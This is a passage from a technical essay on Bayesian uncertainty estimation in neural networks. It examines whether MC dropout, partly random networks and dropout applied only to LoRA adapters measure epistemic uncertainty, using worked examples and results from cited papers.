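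The remedy also has to be applied during training. Someone who turns on dropout in a finished model uses the rate its developers chose, probably for accuracy. An alternative is to search for the rate that gives the highest likelihood on held-out data, but this may select a rate that corrects overconfidence, regardless of how it affects the epistemic score.

### The scale in language models

The same dependence appears in language models. In *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training*, Liu, Benjamin and Zador (2025) calculated a mutual information score for each token from 100 passes at a dropout rate of 0.1. When they varied the rate, the scores rose steadily with it in all the models they tried. They consider this consistent with epistemic uncertainty, arguing that such a measure should increase with noise in the parameters.

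The finding fits the critics' view better. Changing the dropout rate changed the model's score in bits, even though the trained weights and the text stayed the same and the model had therefore learned neither more nor less. The score also rose faster in some models than in others. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of places where each model applies dropout. Phi-3.5-mini has dropout at three levels of the network, whereas the Llama models have it only in attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. A higher score for Phi than for Llama on the same sentence could therefore reflect the models' designs rather than a difference in what they have learned.

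An arbitrary scale is a problem when setting a threshold in bits, comparing models, or adding epistemic and aleatoric variances, but not when deferring the most uncertain 20% of predictions, which depends only on their order. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) draws this distinction after finding that MC dropout compressed mutual information into a narrow range. Such scores may be good enough for picking the most informative example to label, but the work in the thesis also depended on meaningful absolute values, so it used a richer approximation to the posterior.

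Deep ensembles, the main rival to dropout, can also need rescaling. In *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*, Yang and Yee (2023) used them to study missile aerodynamics, leaving out MC dropout because of the dispute over whether it is Bayesian. They found that the ensembles needed rescaling by an amount that depended on the number of networks. If scale were the only fault in dropout scores, ensembles would share it.

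### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs get the same score

In the one-weight network, dropout correctly ranks inputs by uncertainty. For an input x, the dropout variance is 0.44x² and the posterior variance is x²/N, so both increase with the size of x. With two or more weights, the ranking can be wrong.

Suppose two inputs were both always 1 in training, and both trained weights are 2. The training data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. A test input of (1, 1) is familiar, but the prediction for (1, −1) depends entirely on the unknown difference. The table gives the variances, assuming a noise variance of 1, a prior variance of 1 for each weight, and a dropout rate of 0.1.

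| Test input | Posterior variance, 10 observations | Posterior variance, 10,000 observations | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), familiar | 0.095 | 0.0001 | 0.89 |
| (1, −1), unfamiliar | 2 | 2 | 0.89 |

Dropout assigns the same uncertainty to both inputs. Changing or learning the dropout rate multiplies both scores by the same factor, so they stay equal. Deep networks are not linear, and their trained layers may respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, so the example shows only that dropout itself doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

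Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, explain why this happens. Leaving aside the division by 1 − p, dropout either keeps each trained weight or sets it to zero, so in the example it can draw only (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Weights of (3, 1) or (1, 3) fit the training data just as well as (2, 2), but no mask produces them, and three of the four masks produce weights that do not fit. The weights dropout can draw depend on the trained weights and the coordinate axes, not on which other weights fit the data.

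For the same reason, Le Folgoc and colleagues reject the many peaks of the dropout distribution as evidence of a rich posterior. The peaks appear even when the true posterior has only one. In the interpretation they propose, dropout changes the model by adding a prior belief that many weights are zero. Training then finds a single best value for each weight, while the masks at inference are drawn from the prior, with probabilities the user set beforehand. On this reading, the data never update the part of the model that varies between passes.

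Their numerical test used a model with ten adjustable weights, for which they could calculate the exact posterior. Dropout could draw 1,024 sets of weights, none of them the true set, so the true model had zero probability under dropout. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite, compared with 0.84 to 4.25 for several Gaussian approximations. *Variational Bayesian dropout pitfalls and fixes* raises the related objection that the variational objective itself is ill-defined because the dropout distribution is singular relative to the true posterior.

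The zero probability is less damaging than it looks, because any finite collection of networks, including a deep ensemble, would almost certainly miss the exact true weights, yet its predictions could still spread by a sensible amount. An infinite divergence does not measure how badly the method ranks inputs. The positions of the points are a more serious problem because they determine which predictions vary.

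Verdoja and Kyrki find that the ranking also depends on the size of the target. In their linear network, the variance is proportional to the square of the target, so larger predictions appear more uncertain. Expressing a mean temperature of 27 °C as 300 kelvin would multiply the variance by about 120, although the measurements contain the same information. In small nonlinear networks trained on noise-free curves, they also saw a wider spread where the output was larger.

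The last layer of those networks had no bias term, which is a trained constant added to the layer's output. When Verdoja and Kyrki included one and trained on noisy data with a constant mean, the bias took the value of the mean and the weights went to zero. This small design change eliminated the spread that the method uses to measure uncertainty. They note that output size affects the spread most when dropout comes just before the last linear layer, and that nonlinear layers after the last dropout layer can reduce this effect.

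### Tests at training points and in gaps

Experiments with few data points and little noise can isolate epistemic uncertainty. Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022), in *NOMU*, list properties that an uncertainty estimate should have in this setting. It should be zero at noiseless training points, grow with distance from the training points, and shrink to zero throughout the range of the data as the number of points grows without limit. They prove that the exact posterior has the first property for every prior that doesn't contradict the data. If dropout lacks this property, an unusual prior can't be the reason.

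MC dropout failed this test. Heiss and colleagues describe its uncertainty bounds as "tubular", meaning that they form a band around the prediction that does not narrow at the training points. All the methods they compare, including their own, produce relative bounds that a user must multiply by a constant to calibrate. No constant can fix MC dropout's band, because one small enough to remove the excess at the training points would also remove the uncertainty between them. Deep ensembles sometimes produced bounds that were too wide at training points or too narrow far from the data.

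Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested the ranking by leaving a gap in the training data between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained networks on 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a sine wave plus a random quadratic. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units, both with a dropout rate of 0.15. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slow method that approaches the exact posterior if run long enough.

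Both reference methods gave wider 95% intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout interval kept nearly the same width everywhere for all three sample sizes, and was sometimes narrower where there were no data. Raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 widened the dropout interval, so it did respond to the data, but it still was not noticeably wider in the gap.

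The two-dimensional test gave the same result. The network, now with 124 units in each hidden layer, learned a surface from points outside a circle, so its training data did not include the ripples inside. Djupskås and colleagues used 10,000 training points for the network and 500 for the Gaussian process, which gave both a similar fit on the training data. The Gaussian process had a higher variance inside the circle than outside, but the dropout variance was the same in both regions, although the network's errors inside were large.

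Training several networks from different random seeds restored the expected shape. Each network had a roughly constant spread, but the networks followed different curves through the gap, where there was no data to constrain them, so combining their predictions widened the interval there. Training the networks without dropout brought the shape even closer to the two references. The useful disagreement came from the separate training runs, whose extra computation MC dropout is meant to avoid.

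Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject the method, and they advise against interpreting its results as epistemic uncertainty without empirical validation. Their networks were tiny, and they kept the dropout rate at 0.15 for every sample size. A learned rate might have narrowed the interval as data accumulated. It is less clear that it would have widened the interval in the gap, because the probability that a mask removes a unit does not depend on the input.

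These results may be compatible with Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide example, where the spread did widen far from the data. The output of a rectified linear unit can keep growing as the input moves away from the training range, so removing the unit changes the prediction more. Inside a gap between training points, the units' outputs stay moderate, so the masks have no more effect than elsewhere. If this explanation is right, dropout will detect unfamiliar inputs only when they produce large internal values.

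Results from larger networks give more support to using dropout scores to rank inputs by uncertainty. The dropout rate alone cannot explain why indoor scenes had higher epistemic scores than familiar outdoor ones in Kendall and Gal's tests. Liu and colleagues found that a token's mutual information score correlated more strongly with the model's loss on that token than with the entropy of the output. They also report that during fine-tuning the highest scores moved from formatting, such as the end-of-turn marker, to content such as arithmetic. The correlation with loss could still be partly due to both quantities being high wherever many continuations are plausible. Comparing tokens with equal output entropy would show whether the dropout score adds information about the model's errors.

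## The case that randomness in a few weights is enough

In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) prove that a network with very few random weights can produce almost any distribution of outputs. In their experiments, they found no consistent advantage in making every weight random. Gal and Ghahramani's theory requires dropout before every weight layer, which makes dropout only in an adapter look like a compromise to save computation. If Sharma and colleagues are right, having few random weights is not in itself an objection to adapter-only dropout.

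### How one random number can be enough

The proof starts from a result in probability theory called the noise outsourcing lemma. Any random quantity Y that depends on an input X can be written as

Y = g(η, X),

where η is Gaussian noise drawn independently of X. If Y follows a bell curve with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), for example, then g(η, x) = μ(x) + σ(x)η. The noise has the same distribution for every input, and the function g, which is deterministic, turns it into the right distribution for each one. A steeper g could send most negative values of η close to one answer and most positive values close to another, which gives a distribution with two peaks.

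A sufficiently wide neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so it can approximate g as long as both x and η reach the layers that compute the approximation. For a prediction with n dimensions, n random biases are enough, so a network that predicts a single number needs only one, however many other weights it has. Training doesn't have to adjust the distribution of that bias, because the fixed weights transform it into the distribution of predictions.

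The theorem holds under several conditions:

- A continuous g must exist, which roughly means that the distribution of Y is itself continuous.
- The inputs must come from a closed and bounded region.
- The noise must enter before the last layer, and some later layer must be as wide as the approximation requires.
- Enough deterministic units must carry the input intact to the layers after the noise. With rectified linear units this takes two units per input dimension, one for the positive part and one for the negative part.

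Because of the last condition, the theorem does not cover a network whose weights are all random, since a fully random layer can destroy information about the input. Sharma and colleagues demonstrated this by training two small networks of the same design to match the mean and variance of synthetic data. The network with one random bias matched the mean, but the one whose weights all had a standard deviation of at least 0.25 could not.

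Except in classification, networks with randomness only in the last layer are generally not universal either. Their output is a linear combination of the random weights, so Gaussian weights can only give a Gaussian output.

### Full and partial randomness compared

Sharma and colleagues argue that nobody can accurately compute a distribution over all the weights of a large network, even if a Bayesian might want one because all the weights are unknown. They re-examined what may be the most compute-intensive attempt, in which other researchers used 512 specialised processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, on an image classifier. If each of the three independent runs had explored the posterior properly, their predictions should have matched. The runs agreed on 90% of the ordinary test images but on fewer than 60% for some kinds of corrupted image. Resampling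 within a single run gave agreement above 94%, so sampling error does not explain the gap. This weakens the case for fully random networks, but it does not show that partly random ones get closer to the truth.

Their own experiments compared the two kinds of network on eight datasets, using four methods of approximating a posterior, none of which was dropout. With about 50 training points in two clusters, HMC over only the first hidden layer gave an interval that widened between the clusters, much as HMC over all the weights did, and training was about seven times faster. The interval from Djupskås and colleagues' dropout network did not widen in this way. On three small regression datasets, the fit to ordinary test data improved at first as more weights were made random, then changed little. When the test data came from a gap in the training range, the fit improved at first and then got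 worse.

The image experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the trained weights using the curvature of the loss. It had a slightly better negative log-likelihood (NLL) when applied only to the input and output layers than when applied to the whole network, with 900 times fewer random weights. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights reached during training at a high learning rate. It worked best when applied only to the input layer and the first block of layers after that, and applying it to the whole network needed 11 times as much memory.

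The fourth method was variational inference with a separate mean and variance for each random weight. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Random part | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.61% | 0.187 | 79.33% | 0.862 |
| All weights | 94.69% | 0.214 | 77.68% | 0.944 |
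| Input layer | 95.70% | 0.187 | 79.49% | 0.861 |
| Output layer | 95.60% | 0.189 | 78.92% | 0.933 |
| Output layer and last block | 95.59% | 0.168 | 79.00% | 0.834 |

Every partly random network beat the fully random one, even though Sharma and colleagues had tuned settings only for the fully random network. But that network also did worse than the ordinary network, which has no randomness, so beating it is weak evidence for partial randomness. Compared with the ordinary network, making the input layer random barely changed the NLL. Only making both the output layer and the last block random clearly improved it, by about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on CIFAR-100.

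The best subset also depended on the method. SWAG worked best with layers near the input, variational inference had the best NLL with layers near the output, and the Laplace approximation did well with both ends. Sharma and colleagues state that some subsets perform badly. People who fine-tune an adapter have usually decided where it goes before thinking about uncertainty, so knowing that a good subset exists somewhere in the network gives them limited reassurance.

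Another drawback of NLL is that it depends only on the averaged prediction. A more recent comparison, *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025), also tested whether the uncertainty score separates familiar from unfamiliar images. It used variational inference on ResNet-18, a common image classifier, with either all layers random or only the last. The two versions had nearly the same accuracy. They detected unfamiliar images about equally well after training on CIFAR-10, but the fully random network did better after training on CINIC-10, a harder dataset. A network with only a few random weights can therefore be as accurate as a fully random one but worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

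### Choosing the weights that vary

In *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2020) give a different reason for using a small subset. They still aim to approximate the full posterior, but argue that a detailed approximation over a few weights is better than a crude one over all of them. They consider MC dropout crude because it treats weights as independent. A full Gaussian also describes how weights vary together, which takes one number for every pair. Storing those numbers would take about 500 terabytes for all 11.2 million weights of ResNet-18, but takes about 7.2 gigabytes for a subset of 42,438 weights (0.38%).

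The method first trains the network in the usual way, then selects the subset, fits the Gaussian to it and keeps every other weight at its trained value. To select the subset, Daxberger and colleagues try to minimise the Wasserstein distance between the full posterior and the version with most weights fixed. This distance measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the KL divergence, it remains well defined when a weight has all its probability at a single value. If one treats the weights as independent for this step only, the squared distance is simply

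Σ σ_d², summed over the weights that stay fixed,

where σ_d² is the posterior variance of weight d. The best subset of a given size then consists of the weights with the highest variance.

The next table compares this choice with several alternatives on CIFAR-10. The corrupted images have noise, blur or similar damage at the strongest of five levels.

| Method | NLL, clean images | NLL, corrupted images |
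|---|---|---|
| One network, no random weights | 0.46 | 3.03 |
| MC dropout, 16 passes at p = 0.1 | 0.37 | 2.71 |
| 0.38% of weights, chosen at random | 0.43 | 2.82 |
| 0.38% of weights, highest variance | 0.27 | 1.47 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 0.21 | 1.88 |

A well-chosen subset of less than half a percent of the weights beat MC dropout on both corrupted and uncorrupted images, and beat the ensemble on corrupted ones. Even 1,000 weights remained competitive with the ensemble. The choice of weights mattered a lot, since a randomly chosen 0.38% did only slightly better than keeping every weight fixed. Engineers place adapters where they help the model learn a new task, so an adapter's weights are neither a random subset nor one chosen for its variance.

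The selection rule may not be the best one. When Sharma and colleagues tried it on their own CIFAR-10 network, the weights it selected did worse than the input and output layers, even though the selected subset was larger and had a more detailed Gaussian.

The gains in the table also come from how Daxberger and colleagues use the variance. They keep the class that the ordinary network predicts and divide each raw score by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of that score. This softens overconfident predictions, like temperature scaling with a different temperature for each input. It helped much less with recognising unfamiliar images. When they mixed CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers, the network without random weights had an AUROC of 0.86, the ensemble had 0.91, and the other methods were all close to 0.86.

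### A share of the weights is not a share of the influence

A LoRA adapter may hold less than 1% as many weights as the matrix it corrects, but that figure does not measure how much it can change the output. For small changes in the weights, the variance of an output is approximately

Σ J_d(x)² σ_d²,

if the weights vary independently. Here J_d(x) is the rate at which the output changes with weight d for input x. A weight with a large variance contributes nothing if its J_d(x) is zero.

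Daxberger and colleagues ran into this problem when their first estimate of the variances led them to select weights attached to units that were off for every training image. The data did not constrain these weights, so their variance was as large as the prior allowed, but changing them had little effect on the network's output. They switched to an estimate that disregards such weights. This may create another problem, since a unit that is off for every training image could switch on for an unfamiliar one.

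The opposite case is a small number of weights with a large effect. Consider a model with 7 billion weights whose last layer computes one raw score from 4,096 units. Suppose 2,068 of the units each add 0.1 to the score and the other 2,028 each subtract 0.1. The score is then 4, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.98. With a dropout rate of 0.1 on these units alone, the standard deviation of the score is

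√(0.1/0.9) × 0.1 × √4,096 ≈ 2.1.

A pass one standard deviation below the mean gives a probability of about 0.87. All of this variation comes from fewer than one in a million of the model's weights. Randomness near the output can also help trained models in practice. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) cites several earlier works in which last-layer methods reduced overconfidence.

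A small subset can also make up for its size if each of its weights varies more. In their small regression experiment, Daxberger and colleagues scaled the prior variance in inverse proportion to the share of weights left random, so a 50% subset had twice the variance and a 1% subset had 100 times as much. For the image classifiers, they tuned the width of the prior on held-out data. Adapter-only dropout has no such correction, and a wider spread would not ensure that uncertainty increases on the right inputs. In the formula above, where uncertainty increases depends on how J_d(x) changes with x for the few weights that vary.

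### Doubt about the task alone

Partly random networks are often built from a model that has already been trained. For molecules and materials, *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) trains an ordinary network, makes selected layers random with priors based on their trained weights, and freezes the rest. Fine-tuning a large model with LoRA already divides the weights in a similar way. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this division in a method called BayesLoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and makes only the adapter random. BayesLoRA uses learned noise instead of dropout, but the question of what randomness in an adapter can measure applies to both.

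One defense of this choice is that a user who has fine-tuned a model mainly wants to know how uncertain it is about the new task. A company that adapts a language model to sort customer complaints, for example, doesn't need to know how uncertain the model is about medieval history. The adapter contains what the model learned from the complaints, so randomness there should reflect how much uncertainty those examples left about sorting new ones.

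In Bayesian terms, the score would then measure uncertainty about A and B, assuming the frozen weights are correct. This is a legitimate quantity, and estimating it takes less compute than estimating uncertainty about the whole model. Whether it meets the company's needs depends on where the model's mistakes come from. If the model misfiles a complaint because pretraining gave it a poor representation of some technical term, the error affects the task but comes from the frozen weights.

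### Expressing a distribution and finding it

In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) set two requirements for a Bayesian approximation. The family of distributions must contain a good approximation to the posterior, and the training method must then select it. They show that MC dropout can meet the first requirement but fail the second. In a network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units and no dropout on the inputs, the variance between two points cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points, so no choice of weights can make the network more uncertain in a gap. With two hidden layers, they prove that some dropout network can match any continuous mean and variance as closely as desired. In their experiments, however, trained networks with several layers could still fail to show extra uncertainty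 in gaps. Djupskås and colleagues' network also had two hidden layers, so the flat interval they found may have arisen because a suitable distribution existed but training failed to find it.

Sharma and colleagues' theorem concerns only the first requirement, and its proof assumes that training can freely set all the non-random weights to turn the noise into the right distribution. In a model with a frozen base, most of those weights were set before the adapter and its masks were added. Fine-tuning adjusts only A and B, and its loss rewards good predictions on the task examples under random masks. The loss does not directly reward a wider spread on inputs that those examples do not cover.

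For classifiers, the theorem is even less relevant to epistemic uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues point out that a classifier can represent any distribution of labels without random weights, because a deterministic network can output the class probabilities and a single random draw can pick the label. A network that returns 0.5 in every pass and one that alternates between 0.99 and 0.01 both produce each label half the time. Both meet the theorem's standard equally well, but only the second has a high mutual information score.

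## The case that fixed weights hide their own uncertainty

When dropout is applied only to the adapter, the spread between passes doesn't measure how much the prediction would change if pretraining had produced a different but equally plausible base. The law of total variance exactly separates this uncertainty about the base from the uncertainty about the adapter.

### The term that disappears

Let F be the frozen weights, S the stochastic subset and y the output for one input. If both F and S are uncertain, then

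Var(y) = average over F of Var(y | F) + variance over F of mean(y | F).

The first term is the variance that would remain if F were known. The second is how much the mean output varies from one plausible base to another. The identity holds for any network, linear or not.

Adapter-only dropout keeps F at its trained value in every pass, so the variance between passes estimates the first term at a single value of F and omits the second term. More passes make the estimate more precise but don't recover the second term. The estimate of the first term can also be wrong if Var(y | F) varies with F. Suppose a frozen weight multiplies the adapter's output, and the weight's plausible values have mean 1 and variance 1. The average of its square is then 2, so fixing the weight at 1 gives only half of the first term.

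Mutual information splits in the same way:

I(y; F, S) = I(y; S | F) + I(y; F).

The left side is the score from varying all the weights. The first term on the right is the average score with the base held fixed, and the second is the disagreement between bases after averaging over the adapter. Suppose two bases are equally plausible. With one, the passes alternate between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 for class A, and with the other they alternate between 0.01 and 0.03. The last three columns of the table are in bits.

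| What varies | Averaged prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter only, first base | 0.98 | 0.141 | 0.138 | 0.004 |
| Adapter only, second base | 0.02 | 0.141 | 0.138 | 0.004 |
| Adapter and base | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0.862 |

A user has only one of these base models, so they get a confident prediction with almost no disagreement. The score for all the weights is more than 200 times as large.

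### A ranking that reverses

An understated score can also rank inputs in the wrong order. If it didn't, the understatement would do little harm. Take the linear model y = Fx₁ + Sx₂ with independent weights, where the frozen weight F has variance 1 and the adapter weight S has variance 0.01. The total variance is x₁² + 0.01x₂², but fixing F leaves only 0.01x₂², so the score no longer depends on x₁.

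| Input (x₁, x₂) | Total variance | Variance with F fixed |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.0025 | 0.0025 |

The prediction for (2, 0.5) has 200 times the total variance of the other prediction but only a quarter of its variance with F fixed. A system that used the variance with F fixed to defer the more uncertain case would therefore defer the wrong one. Rescaling the variances would not correct their order. The error does not come from dropout either, because the example uses the correct variance for S, and even a perfect posterior over the adapter would give the same wrong order.

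The example treats the two weights as independent, but fine-tuning fits the adapter to one base. In the earlier model with two weights of 2, trained only on the input (1, 1), the data determined only the sum of the weights. Suppose one of them is the frozen weight F and the other is the adapter weight S. With F fixed at 2, enough examples determine that S is 2, and the exact posterior for S gives almost no uncertainty on any input. If pretraining had given F the value 1 or 3 instead, fine-tuning would have given S the value 3 or 1. All three pairs of weights predict 4 for the familiar input (1, 1), but for (1, −1) they predict −2, 0 and 2 when F is 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

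If F has variance 1, the total variance for (1, −1) is 4, and more fine-tuning examples of the same kind don't reduce it. The adapter compensates for errors in the base on inputs like the fine-tuning data, but nothing makes it do so on other inputs. So the omitted term can be small on familiar inputs and large on unfamiliar ones, where a warning matters most. Adapter-only dropout at a rate of 0.1 would give both inputs a variance of 0.44, so it would not produce the warning either.

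### Inputs that produce no variance

Doyle (2025), in *BayesLoRA*, proves that applying dropout only to the adapter gives some inputs no variance at all. The method gets its randomness from MC dropout, unlike the other method of the same name, which uses learned noise. Doyle acknowledges that it captures no uncertainty about the pretrained weights and does not correct any overconfidence in the base model.

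The rank r is smaller than d, the number of entries in x, so Ax = 0 for every input x in a subspace of dimension at least d − r. If dropout applies the mask m to the r entries of Ax, the adapter computes B(m ⊙ Ax). For an input in that subspace, this is zero whatever the mask, and Wx is the same in every pass. The layer therefore gives the same output in every pass, however unusual the input is.

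Doyle estimates how much of the input space an adapter covers by considering inputs that point in random directions. By symmetry, each of the d dimensions carries on average 1/d of such a vector's squared length, so the r dimensions to which A responds carry r/d of it. Doyle's experiment used rank-64 adapters on DistilBERT, a small language model whose layers mostly pass on vectors of 768 numbers, so the share is 64/768, or 8.3%. For a rank-8 adapter on a vector of 4,096 numbers, it is 0.2%. Because variance depends on squared length, the shares for the standard deviation are the square roots of these, about 29% and 4%.

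These percentages are not detection rates. A random vector x almost never satisfies Ax = 0 exactly, so nearly every input produces some variance. Vectors inside a trained network are also far from random, and unfamiliar text may resemble the fine-tuning text in many of the directions that matter.

Fine-tuning also trains A to respond to the fine-tuning inputs, so if variance grows with the adapter's output, familiar inputs should tend to get more variance than random ones. Doyle expects the opposite, arguing that the projections of inputs near the fine-tuning data remain bounded, but bounded projections can still be larger than those of unfamiliar inputs. In Doyle's small experiment, film reviews from the training set did get less variance than a sentence about company earnings, but the model's probabilities for the reviews were also close to 0 or 1, where the softmax flattens any noise.

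Doyle gives the variance as

p(1 − p) ‖BAx‖²,

which is the squared length of the adapter's output times a constant. This is not correct for masks that switch the r components on and off separately. Let aᵢ be the i-th number in Ax and bᵢ the i-th column of B, so that the output is the sum of the vectors aᵢbᵢ. Variances of independent terms add, so the variance summed over all outputs is

p(1 − p) Σ aᵢ² ‖bᵢ‖².

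Doyle's formula adds the components' contributions and then squares the sum, but the variance is found by squaring each contribution before adding. Take an adapter with two components and one output, at a dropout rate of 0.1. If the components contribute 1 and 1, the formula gives 0.36, but the true variance is 0.18. If they contribute 1 and −1, the formula gives 0, but the true variance is still 0.18 because a mask that removes only one component leaves the other uncancelled.

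The formula would be right if a single random switch turned the whole adapter on or off, or if the masks were applied to the separate outputs of B. The zero-variance result still holds after the correction. In practice B has far more rows than columns, for example 4,096 by 8, so the adapter's output is normally zero only when Ax is zero. Both formulas give zero in that case.

### Where the mask falls

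The zero-variance result depends on masking after A. Suppose A = (1, −1), B = 1, and the dropout rate is 0.1. For the input (1, 1), the adapter's output is zero, and masking after A has no effect. Masking the input instead removes exactly one of the two numbers in 18% of passes. In those passes the output is plus or minus 1.11 after the usual division by 0.9, so the variance across all passes is 0.22.

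| Input | Adapter output without dropout | Variance, mask after A | Variance, mask on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

With input masking, the variance of one output is p/(1 − p) times the sum of wⱼ²xⱼ², where w is the corresponding row of BA. The sum is zero only if every product wⱼxⱼ is zero, so there is no longer a large space of inputs with zero variance. The drawback appears in the second row of the table, where both inputs have a variance of 0.22 although the adapter responds strongly to one and not at all to the other. The variance for (1, 1) is also not evidence of uncertainty about the base, since it would be the same if F were known exactly.

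The same distinction arises in *BaLoRA*, where Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) add Gaussian noise to each entry of A. The noise variance is the squared entry times a factor α(x) that a small extra network computes from the input. They write that inputs in the null space of A, where Ax = 0, carry no uncertainty, but their own formula contradicts this. It gives component i of the adapter a variance of α(x) times the sum of Aᵢⱼ²xⱼ². For A = (1, −1) and the input (1, 1), Ax = 0 but the variance is 2α(x), because independent noise on the entries of A breaks the cancellation, as a mask on the input does.

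Software libraries differ on where they apply the dropout mask. PyTorch's torchtune library applies dropout to x before A, which its documentation describes as the order in the original LoRA implementation. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmpretrain.models.peft.lora*, which is for vision models, uses the same order. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components._peft.lora* can apply dropout before or after the adapter, and the default is after. OpenMMLab and NVIDIA also set the dropout rate to zero by default, so all the passes are identical unless the engineer changes the rate.

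Doyle's paper puts the dropout mask in more than one place. In the description of the method, Doyle masks the r numbers in Ax, and in the theory, individual entries of the matrix that maps those numbers back up to the full width. The zero-variance result holds for both. But Doyle ran the experiment with Hugging Face's PEFT library, and if PEFT follows the original LoRA order, the experiment masked the input. In that case, neither the formula nor the zero-variance result applies to the scores Doyle measured.

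### Many adapters and nonlinear layers

An exact zero is also less likely in a whole network than in one layer. Doyle placed adapters on several matrices, including the query, key and value matrices of the attention operation, and these three receive the same vector. Together, three rank-64 adapters can respond to up to 192 of its 768 dimensions, or 25%. For three rank-8 adapters and 4,096 dimensions, the figure is only 0.6%. But a sentence has one vector for each token, and the final outputs are certain to agree exactly only if Ax is zero for every token and every adapter.

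The frozen layers can also amplify or shrink the random differences that earlier adapters introduce, so the final spread depends partly on the frozen weights. This is the most likely way for adapter-only dropout to detect problems in the base model. An unfamiliar input may cause the frozen layers to amplify small differences, which would raise the uncertainty score even though the adapter responds weakly.

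Sensitivity to disturbances differs from uncertainty about the weights. Suppose a frozen layer receives a number u from an adapted layer and computes 3u, while an equally plausible version of the layer computes 3u + 10. Both versions triple the noise in u, so dropout gives the same spread with either one, even though their predictions differ by 10. Depth and nonlinearity mean that adapter-only dropout can produce spread on inputs outside the adapter's few directions, but that spread still leaves out uncertainty about the frozen weights. Whether sensitivity is higher where the base model is more uncertain has to be tested, and the answer may differ from one model to another.

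### Frozen uncertainty under the name "aleatoric"

Some of the uncertainty in the base does reach the output, but under the wrong label. Coscia and colleagues divide the variance of a prediction as follows, with ω for the random adapter weights:

Var(y | x) = variance over ω of mean(y | x, ω) + average over ω of Var(y | x, ω).

They call the first term epistemic and the second aleatoric. This is the law of total variance again, now used to separate the adapter's weights from all other sources of uncertainty in the output. They describe the aleatoric term as the "intrinsic predictive uncertainty of the base model conditioned on fixed weights". But the spread of a fixed base model's predictions may not be aleatoric in the usual sense, because more pretraining data might reduce it.

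If the base model gives even odds on the Swahili question, for example, fine-tuning on an unrelated task hardly changes those odds. The decomposition then counts the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric, although a few more pages of Swahili in pretraining would have removed it.

A model that estimates its own noise can count error from a wrong frozen weight as noise. Suppose the true rule is y = 3x₁ + x₂ plus noise of variance 0.25, but the frozen weight on x₁ is 2 and the adapter can respond only to x₂. Let x₁ vary independently of x₂ with mean 0 and variance 1. Fine-tuning will find the right weight for x₂, and the remaining error will be x₁ plus the noise. The model's estimate of the noise variance will then approach 1.25, four fifths of it from the wrong frozen weight. More fine-tuning data will shrink the uncertainty about the adapter towards zero but leave this estimate near 1.25.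 Training the frozen weight on the same data would bring the estimate down to 0.25. An adapter that could respond to x₁ could also correct the error, so the mislabelling applies to errors the adapter cannot correct.

In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's terms, freezing the weights F turns doubt about them from approximation uncertainty (whether training found the best weights) into model uncertainty (whether any setting of the adapter can represent the truth with this base).

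A team that collects new examples only where epistemic uncertainty is high would skip the Swahili question, treating it as a coin toss. Total entropy avoids this mistake because it includes the full bit however it is labeled, so it may be the safer score to rank by for a model with a frozen base. But it doesn't protect against a base that is confident and wrong. In the example with two plausible bases, a user with either one would get a total entropy of only 0.141 bits, compared with 1 bit for all the weights, because the calculation leaves out the uncertainty about the base instead of counting it as aleatoric.

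### How much doubt pretraining leaves

Freezing the pretrained weights hides little if there is little uncertainty about them. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons to think that the main problem lies in fine-tuning. Pretraining datasets are very large, and earlier work had found large pretrained models reasonably well calibrated without any Bayesian treatment. Fine-tuned models, by contrast, are often overconfident, and they usually learn the new task from much less data. Yang and colleagues therefore fitted a Gaussian posterior to the adapter weights alone, about 6 million in a model with 7 billion, and concentrated on tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples.

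This is a good argument for starting with the adapter. The two-weight example shows roughly how certain we must be about the base to stop there. For the inputs (0.1, 1) and (2, 0.5), fixing F puts their uncertainties in the right order only if the variance of F is below about 0.0019. That is less than a fifth of the adapter's variance and over 500 times smaller than the original value of 1. Pretraining might well make the variance that small for common words and ordinary grammar.

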